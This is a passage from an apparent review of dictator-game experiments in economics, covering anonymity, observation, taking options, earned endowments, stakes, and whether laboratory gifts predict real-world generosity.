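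This is strong evidence that dictators care what others can infer about them, but why they care is less clear. The students were all taking economics courses at the same university, and a dictator might have worried that people would treat him differently afterwards, which would be discipline, at least in part. Andreoni and Bernheim say they did not need, for their purposes, to separate concern for the audience's reaction from concern about later contact.

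Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had found a similar effect in 2007 with a timer. Dictators could either give each player $5 or take $6 and give the recipient $1. In the standard version, 26% chose the unequal division. In another, a computer picked one of the two divisions at random if the dictator took too long, and the recipient couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had decided. About a quarter of the dictators let the time run out, and 55% of the rest chose the unequal division.

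Van der Weele and colleagues gave the same excuse to people who were responding to something another player had done. In their trust game, the second player received tripled money from the first and decided whether to return enough to leave them both with equal amounts. In another game, the first player could take money from the second, who could pay to punish him. The timer made no significant difference to either decision, although the same excuse had greatly reduced sharing with a passive recipient. Only 2 of 256 decisions were left to the computer. With 64 second players in each version, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

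### Knowing the other person's name

Experimenters can also reduce anonymity, but this usually changes more than whether the dictator feels observed. In *What's in a Name?*, Charness and Gneezy (2000) paired students at Tilburg University with students at the University of Amsterdam so that partners would not know each other. The players learned each other's family names in half of the games, with 30 pairs in each version.

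| | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Average dictator gift | 18.3% | 27.2% |
| Dictators who gave nothing | 43% | 27% |
| Dictators who gave half or more | 20% | 43% |
| Average ultimatum offer | 43.2% | 45.3% |

The increase in dictator gifts was statistically significant, but the increase in ultimatum offers was not. Charness and Gneezy argue that knowing the responder's name doesn't make proposers more generous because they are too busy thinking about what the responder will accept. Another possible reason is that ultimatum offers had less room to rise, since half of the proposers already offered an even split when they didn't know the responder's name.

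A name may have made the recipient seem more like a real person, which is how Charness and Gneezy interpret the result. They call this a reduction in social distance, meaning that the two people feel closer. Dictators who thought the recipient would know their names might also have cared more about their image. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, so it doesn't clearly show whether being seen makes dictators give more.

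Bohnet and Frey's 1999 experiment in Zurich raises the same difficulty. In one version, the dictators and recipients stood up and looked at each other for a few seconds, and no dictator kept everything. But as Andreoni and Bernheim point out, these students were all taking the same course. They could expect to see each other again, and perhaps to hear about what they had given.

Publicity doesn't always make people more generous. Charness and Gneezy mention a classroom experiment by Dufwenberg and Muren in which fewer dictators gave anything when they had to collect their payment on stage. If an audience simply made people want to look generous, we would expect more of them to give.

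### Pictures of eyes

If people respond automatically to being watched, a picture of eyes might make them give more even when they know nobody is there. Haley and Fessler reported such an effect in 2005, and several laboratory and field studies supported it. The effect attracted attention partly because it offered an explanation for why people give in anonymous experiments. Some part of the mind might keep protecting their reputation even when it isn't at stake.

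Larger studies have been less encouraging. Raihani and Bshary (2012), in *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*, recruited 388 dictators from 46 countries online and gave each one 50 cents to divide. Those who saw eyes gave 15 cents on average, compared with 16 cents for those who saw a black square and 17 cents for those who saw no picture. These differences were not significant. Dictators who saw flowers gave 19 cents, significantly more than those who saw a black square or no picture. Nobody had predicted an effect of flowers, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

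Raihani and Bshary suggest that eyes might work only in fairly public places, because people alone at their own computers know that nobody can see them. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) tested the effect in a laboratory with 355 Canadian students, who each had $10 to divide. They showed the eyes only briefly before the decision, because Sparks and Barclay had found that the effect wears off with longer exposure. The new study had a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Sparks and Barclay found.

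The eyes had no significant effect on gifts and didn't make students feel watched either. Asked on a seven-point scale whether somebody was watching how much they gave, students who saw the eyes averaged 2.39, compared with 2.74 for those who saw a blank background. If anything, the eyes made them feel slightly less watched, although students answered the question several minutes after seeing the pictures.

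More surprisingly, making the decisions public had no significant effect. Students wore visible numbers and knew that the experimenter would write each number and decision on a board. They did feel more observed, with an average rating of 3.64. Sixty-two percent gave half or more, compared with 54% in the two private versions combined. But so many people already gave half in private that an audience had little room to increase gifts.

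Rotella and colleagues also found no clear sign that eyes or publicity increased giving only among selfish people. Before the experiment, many of the students answered questions about how they would divide points with a stranger. Those who preferred equal divisions gave $4.33 on average, and those who preferred more for themselves gave $3.29. The gap did not differ significantly between the three versions, although too few students had usable answers for a sensitive test.

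Pictures of eyes have not held up well as an explanation of dictators' gifts, but these failures don't rule out other effects. In a 2019 review, Dear, Dutton and Fox concluded that such pictures can reduce antisocial behaviour, and they may do more to stop people from behaving badly than to make them generous.

### Observers who can't respond

An apparently live observer is a stronger test than a picture. Cañigueral and Hamilton (2019), in *Being watched*, showed people video clips of two supposed charity volunteers, presented once as a live call and once as a recording. Participants tended to make more prosocial choices, such as donating money, when they believed the volunteer could see them. The volunteers' faces and manner can't explain the difference, because the clips were the same both times. But the final sample had only 32 people, after the experimenters excluded nine others who didn't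 believe the call was live. Participants may also have felt a special pressure to donate because the observers appeared to work for the charity.

Rotella and colleagues report the results of a 2018 meta-analysis of economic games by Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson. The correlation between being observed and giving was 0.12 when the observation had no consequences within the experiment, and 0.25 when people expected it to affect how others would treat them. Being seen therefore seems to increase generosity by itself, but the effect is about twice as strong when a reputation can bring rewards or punishments.

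An experiment with two groups of equal size would need about 270 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller correlation. None of the comparisons of dictators in this section had nearly that many. A null result in any one of them, such as the Penn State finding that the experimenter's knowledge had no detectable effect, is therefore consistent with an effect of average size, but not with the much larger effect that Hoffman and colleagues' results seemed to imply, unless the effect depends on how the experimenter describes the game.

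Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt (2019), in *When a Nudge Backfires*, compared observation with and without consequences in the same experiment. A player and a charity each started with 100 units. The player could give some of his money to the charity, with the experimenters doubling the gift, or take some of the charity's money for himself. A second player had a separate cash box with 100 units and could pass any amount from it to the first player, again doubled, at no cost to herself.

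In the baseline version, nobody else in the experiment saw what the first player did, so he had only his opinion of himself to protect. In another version, an uninvolved third player saw his decision but couldn't respond to it. In the last version, the second player saw it before deciding what to do with the cash box, so giving to the charity could earn the first player money.

When the second player could see the decision, people gave more to the charity and took less from it. When an uninvolved observer was watching instead, people were no more generous overall, and there were signs that they took more. In a follow-up online experiment with a larger and more varied group, people took significantly more when an uninvolved observer was watching.

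Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt propose that this happens because people start comparing themselves with the observer. The observer in the laboratory experiment was sure to earn 100 units, so a player who gave 50 units to the charity would end up with less than the observer, and might mind this more when that person was looking on. Their follow-up experiments supported this idea. They also found that people behaved more generously when prompted to think about what others normally do in the same situation, and that this prompt worked better when somebody was watching.

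## Why dictators give anything and what their gifts measure

Many dictators give money even when nobody can trace the gift to them, so neither future rewards nor an audience can fully explain why they give. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than 600 versions of the game from studies published up to 2010. On average, dictators gave 28.3% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. About four in ten gave some other amount, although Fehr and Schmidt's basic model allows only nothing or half.

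Later estimates of the average have been similar. Cochard and colleagues found 25.3% using a stricter selection of studies, and Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, found 27.5%.

Gifts vary with who is playing and where the money came from. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, combined the decisions of 15,016 dictators. Women gave 4 percentage points more than men, or 3.1 points more excluding studies where dictators could only give everything or nothing. But Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović (2022), in *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game*, found that women gave less than men to close friends and relatives. In Engel's analysis, students gave about 10 points less than other people. The origin of the money mattered more. Dictators who had earned it gave about 17 points less, and recipients who had earned it received about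 13 points more.

These averages don't show why dictators give. A dictator who gives $3 might want the other person to have it, might be following a rule about sharing windfalls, or might be doing out of habit what he would do anywhere else.

### Concern for the recipient

In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller looked for evidence of real concern for others. They reasoned that people who value a stranger's earnings should treat giving like any other purchase and make consistent choices as its price changes. They had 176 students divide tokens with an anonymous partner. Each student made at least eight decisions, in which a token was sometimes worth more to the partner than to the student, making giving cheap, and sometimes worth less.

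A dictator's choices can contradict each other. Say she has $10, and each dollar she gives is worth a dollar to the recipient. She gives $5. She could have kept $7 and given $3, so she apparently prefers $5 each to $7 for herself and $3 for the recipient, let alone $2. Next she has $8, and each dollar she gives becomes $2. This time she gives $1, which leaves her with $7 and the recipient with $2. But she could have kept $5 and left the recipient $6, which is as good for her as the earlier even split and better for the recipient. If extra money for either person never makes an outcome less attractive to her, no fixed preference can produce both choices.

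GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out contradictions like this one, including those that appear only across a longer chain of choices. About 90% of the students never violated it. Many students' choices also fitted a simple pattern exactly. The table shows how many of 60 tokens each type of dictator would pass on at three prices.

| What the dictator wants | A token is worth twice as much to the recipient | A token is worth the same to both | A token is worth twice as much to the dictator | Students who fit exactly |
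|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most money for himself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| Equal earnings | 20 | 30 | 40 | 14% |
| The largest total | 60 | Any number | 0 | 6% |

When Andreoni and Miller assigned everybody else to the closest pattern, 47% were mainly selfish, 30% mainly wanted equal earnings and 22% mainly wanted the largest total. So a preference that includes the other person's money can describe the choices of about half of these students at many prices.

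Consistent choices don't show why a dictator gives, though. A dictator who gave away a third of her tokens every time, whatever they were worth, would never violate GARP. She would seem to have carefully weighed both people's earnings when she had only applied a rule of thumb.

The students may also have been more sensitive to the price of giving because each of them was both a dictator and somebody else's recipient. In the studies Engel pooled, people who played both roles responded more strongly to that price than those who were only dictators.

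### Rules about how much to keep

Bolton, Katok and Zwick propose that dictators give because they follow personal and social rules. In their account, a dictator decides how much he may fairly keep and leaves the rest, without thinking much about what the money will do for the recipient.

This would explain why their dictators gave about the same total to ten people as to one, and why about half of them treated indistinguishable strangers differently. A dictator who cared about each recipient would normally treat them alike, but one who thinks he may keep $8 of the day's $10 has done his duty once he has left $2, however he divides it.

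Rules can also explain why the wording of the instructions affects gifts. Steven Levitt and John List put this idea into a formula in 2007, which List later used to interpret his own experiments. A person's utility from an action *a* is

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the value of the money the person ends up with. *M* is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which depends on the stakes (*v*), the social norms that apply (*n*) and how closely others are watching (*s*). People can make different choices in two games with identical amounts of money if they think different norms apply.

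A theory like this can explain any result after the fact, because a researcher can always suppose that the norm was different. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the norm separately. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber did so in 2013 by asking people how socially acceptable various actions were, and paying them if their answers matched the most common answer. Flage reports that people rated taking money as less acceptable than failing to give it, even when both led to the same final amounts.

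A person can follow a rule and still care about others. She may have adopted the rule because she thinks strangers matter, and then stopped asking whether this particular stranger does.

### Habits from everyday life

In everyday life, the people we treat badly can often complain, retaliate or avoid us. Someone who shares by habit will therefore usually do well, without working out each time who might hear about it. The economist Ken Binmore, who worked on the learning simulations with Gale and Samuelson, argues that people bring such habits into the laboratory. A dictator game takes a few minutes, which is hardly long enough to unlearn them. On this view, a gift in an anonymous game comes from a habit that makes sense in everyday life, and it is weak evidence of what the dictator wants for the recipient.

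Unlike simple altruism, the habit explanation predicts that gifts will shrink as people gain experience with a game in which generosity is never rewarded, and they often do. The dictators who came to the laboratory in Magdeburg three times took more on each visit, and in Engel's analysis dictators gave about 6 percentage points less when they played repeatedly.

The usual reply is that people adjust at once when reputation starts or stops mattering. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders immediately adjusted their acceptance thresholds, and dictators in the Anticipation Game similarly cut their gifts in the final round. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's helping game, a quarter of the players helped only when they had a visible record.

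This is a good answer to the claim that people can't tell an anonymous game from ordinary life, but a weaker one to the claim that habit determines where they start. Responders without a reputation still refused offers below about 3 out of 10, and dictators in the last round of the Anticipation Game still gave about twice the minimum. People could deliberately adjust from a habitual starting point, and the refusals and gifts that remain would then come from habit. These experiments also draw attention to reputation by switching it on and off, whereas someone who plays a single dictator game has nothing to compare it with.

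The reply also doesn't refute an evolutionary version of the argument. If neighbours usually found out when someone kept everything, natural selection may have favoured people who felt uneasy about doing so, and a dictator might feel that unease even while knowing that nobody will find out. But this version is compatible with the other explanations. It describes how people came to care about recipients or rules, and the dictator still gives because of that care.

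### When dictators can also take money

If dictators give because they prefer some final amounts to others, adding an option they don't want shouldn't change what they choose. List tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Every player started with $5, and dictators received another $5, which they could share in steps of 50 cents. In other versions, dictators could also take money from the recipient.

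A dictator who gives $1, leaving himself $9 and the recipient $6, prefers that outcome to keeping $10 and leaving her $5. If he is now also allowed to take $1, he can still give $1 with the same result. He might switch if he liked taking $1 even better, but that would be strange for someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, for example, anybody who gives something in the original game gives the same amount when he can take, and only people who gave nothing should take.

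| What dictators could do | Number of dictators | Gave something | Average result for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gained $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Lost $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | Lost $1.00 |

The option to take $1 halved the share of dictators who gave anything, and the option to take $5 nearly eliminated giving. Different students played each version, so the results don't show that any one person behaved inconsistently, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

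Not all the dictators were ruthless, however. Many of those who could take $5 took less, and nearly twice as many took the full amount when the limit was $5 as when it was $1. List suggests that dictators have moral qualms about taking. If taking makes a dictator feel as bad as losing $2 would, he will take $5 but leave $1 alone.

List uses a social norm to explain why people stopped giving, which a moral reluctance to take money doesn't explain. A dictator may feel that he has to give something when giving nothing is the meanest option, but if he could have taken money, giving nothing already shows some restraint. Concern for his image would have the same effect, because a dictator who leaves the recipient's $5 alone no longer looks entirely selfish, to others or to himself.

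Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, independently reached a similar result with dictators who could give up to seven units or take up to two. He concludes, more sharply than List, that either gifts are an artefact of the experiment or people judge an option by comparing it with the others available. Either way, a gift doesn't reveal a concern for others that exists independently of the situation.

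Other researchers have also found that dictators give less when they can take money from the recipient. Engel's analysis showed no significant effect of an option to take, but in 2014 Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann corrected how he had coded that option and found a substantial negative effect. In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, the share of dictators who gave fell from 74% to 34% when taking was allowed.

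*Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) provides the best clue to why this happens. In the experiment, held in Brno, dictators started with €15 and recipients with €5. When dictators could only give, 64% gave something. When they could also take up to €3, 42% gave, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The most selfish option was about equally popular in both versions, with 36% keeping everything when they couldn't take and 32% taking the full €3 when they could. So the change came mainly from people who would otherwise have given something.

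Abraham and Krčál also asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. Dictators thought recipients expected to gain about €1 when taking was not an option, and to lose about 70 cents when it was. The norm explanation requires this difference, although people may also report low expectations to justify what they have just done.

In two further versions, recipients decided whether to enter the game, somewhat like a person who decides whether to ask for help. The share of dictators who gave fell only from 50% to 43% when they could also take. Abraham and Krčál hope that such a game might measure altruism more reliably. The evidence is preliminary, because each version had fewer than 40 dictators and the drop was not significantly different from the one in the earlier versions.

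### When all the money starts with the recipient

In a taking game, the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible outcomes are the same as in an ordinary dictator game. With $10 at stake, taking $7 and giving $3 both leave the dictator with $7 and the recipient with $3. Someone who cares only about the final amounts should therefore leave the recipient the same amount in both games.

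Flage pooled 7,262 decisions from 39 experiments with taking games. Recipients ended up with 35.5% of the money on average, compared with 27.5% in giving games. The effect is small enough that individual experiments can miss it. Fourteen studies found that recipients did better in the taking game, three found that they did worse, and 16 found no significant difference.

Some people will pay to avoid taking. Flage describes an experiment by Oleg Korenok and colleagues in which most dictators gave up a substantial part of their money to play a giving game rather than a taking game with the same possible payoffs.

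A single rule against taking what belongs to somebody else could explain why recipients in List's experiment lose when dictators can take, but recipients in Flage's gain when dictators can only take. The rule protects the recipient's whole $10 in the taking game, but only her original $5 in List's game. A dictator who does nothing in List's game has therefore already obeyed it.

### When the dictator has earned the money

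Most dictators divide money that an experimenter has just handed them. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators earn the money first and found that they gave much less. When the dictators were also completely anonymous, 95% gave nothing. In an earlier anonymous experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, about 40% of dictators shared unearned money.

This is as close as dictators have come to the prediction for players who want only money. The result came from both conditions together, so the 95% doesn't measure the effect of earning alone. But Hoffman and colleagues had also found that gifts fell by half when sellers won their role in a quiz.

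*Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* suggests that a gain in wealth does not always make people feel that the money is theirs. Dictators who doubled their money by luck gave away about 37% of it, while those who kept the same amount or lost about half gave about 27%. So people seem to become less generous when they think they deserve the money, not simply when they have gained some.

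Experimenters can't assume that making participants work for money will make them feel that they own it. In *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour in Standard Economic Games*, some participants did squats or handled pipette tips for their money and others received it for nothing. Most of the workers felt that they had earned the money, and none of the others did. But only 12 of the 30 people in each working group felt that they owned it, compared with 10 of the 30 who had done nothing.

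Dictators are also less likely to take money that the recipient has earned. In the last version of List's experiment, both players spent 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity. The dictator received $10 for this and the recipient $5. Of the 47 dictators, 66 percent neither gave nor took anything, and only 13 took money. They seem to have respected what each person had worked for, because more of them should have taken the recipient's $5 if earning had merely made them more selfish.

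These results are consistent with people caring about fairness, since many people think it fair to divide a windfall evenly and to let workers keep their wages. But the results count against theories that define fairness by the final amounts alone, and against using a gift from a windfall to predict what somebody will do with a salary.

### Higher stakes

Dictators still give when more money is at stake, at least over the range that researchers have usually tested, which makes it harder to dismiss their gifts as cheap gestures. Forsythe and colleagues' dictators gave similar proportions of $5 and $10. Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues found no effect on the proportion when they raised the sum from $10 to $100. List and Cherry made the same increase in 2008, but their dictators gave a smaller share, though more dollars.

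In Engel's pooled data, as in List and Cherry, dictators kept a larger share as the sum grew. A dictator might, for example, give $3 out of $10 and $20 out of $100. The share he gives falls from 30% to 20%, but he gives a stranger $17 more. Whether this makes him more or less generous depends on whether the gift is measured in dollars or as a percentage.

In the Levitt and List formula, higher stakes make keeping the money more valuable but also make leaving the other person with nothing morally worse, so giving could rise or fall. Changing the stakes therefore does less to distinguish between the explanations than letting dictators take money from the other person or changing who earned it.

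### What the critics doubt

Any good measure of altruism should vary with the price of giving or with how much the recipient needs the money. Critics object that gifts also respond to changes that shouldn't matter to somebody who cares only about how much each person ends up with. For example, a gift of $1 is worth the same to the recipient whether or not the dictator could have taken a dollar instead.

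List thinks the ordinary game makes participants feel they are expected to give. An experimenter, whom they see as having some authority, hands one of them money and asks whether she would like to share it with somebody who received less. A student who gives $2 may be doing what the situation seems to call for, and she might keep everything if the experimenter also let her take $5 from the other person.

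The gifts still mean something, because dictators who follow a norm give up real money to do so. List also stresses that people avoid the most selfish outcome in every version. He concludes that social preferences matter, but not in the form that Fehr and Schmidt's model gives them. As Andreoni and Miller found, people respond to the price of giving in a remarkably orderly way within one kind of game. But they don't seem to apply a single exchange rate between their own money and a stranger's across different situations.

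A single gift is also a weak measure of how altruistic an individual is. *Second-to-Fourth Digit Ratio Has a Non-Monotonic Impact on Altruism* reports a correlation of only 0.327 between the gifts that the same students made in October 2010 and May 2011, so one gift accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. If the differences between each student's two gifts were random noise, even a perfect measure of generosity outside the laboratory could correlate with a single gift at most at √0.327, or about 0.57. Real records of behaviour are noisy too, which lowers this maximum further. Some students may have changed over those seven months, but that would also limit how well one gift could predict later behaviour.

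### Gifts and conduct outside the laboratory

List asks why students around the world send anonymous cash to strangers in experiments when people rarely do this anywhere else. He answers that people follow the norms of the situation they are in. Most people will help an old lady across the street if they happen to be standing next to her. In his view, the dictator game creates a similar feeling of responsibility, which they wouldn't have towards strangers in general.

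Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested this with people who didn't know they were in an experiment. In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013), an actor at a bus stop in Las Vegas pretended to be leaving town in a hurry and gave a stranger some casino chips, while a second actor waited nearby. None of the strangers gave the second actor any chips, even when the first had mentioned splitting them. When the researchers told people it was an experiment, many shared, much as dictators do in laboratories.

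Jan Stoop found the opposite in the Netherlands. In *From the lab to the field* (2014), people could keep cash that reached them in an envelope or pass it on. Students were about as generous as non-students, and neither being in a laboratory nor knowing about the experiment made much difference.

The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. One difference is how people got the money. The stranger in Las Vegas received the chips as a gift, and nobody else had an obvious claim to them. Money that arrives in an envelope may seem to belong to somebody else, and dictators in the laboratory are also more reluctant to take money that seems to be someone else's than to keep a gift.

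These experiments compare groups, but testing whether generous dictators are generous people requires following the same individuals. Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner did this in 2013 by sending former dictators a letter that appeared to be misdelivered and contained as much money as they had divided in the laboratory. The letter came four to five weeks after the game in one study and two years after it in another. Both times, people who had given something as dictators returned the letter more often than those who had given nothing. Returning a lost letter is honest as well as generous, so the result may reflect a general tendency to follow rules.

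Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier compared what Zurich students donated in an experiment with what the same students donated, before or after it, to two university funds when registering for a semester. Students who gave more in the experiment tended to give more outside it, but the relationship was far from perfect, and people were more generous in the experiment.

The most systematic comparison is less favourable. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez had the same people play several games, including the dictator game, and then gave them opportunities to help or donate in what seemed to be ordinary situations. They also asked about past behaviour. Choices in the games explained little of what people did in these situations or said they had done in the past. A single gift is a noisy measure, so some of this failure would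 have occurred even if generosity were a stable trait. Averaging several gifts from each person could reduce the noise, but it wouldn't help if people apply different norms inside and outside the laboratory.
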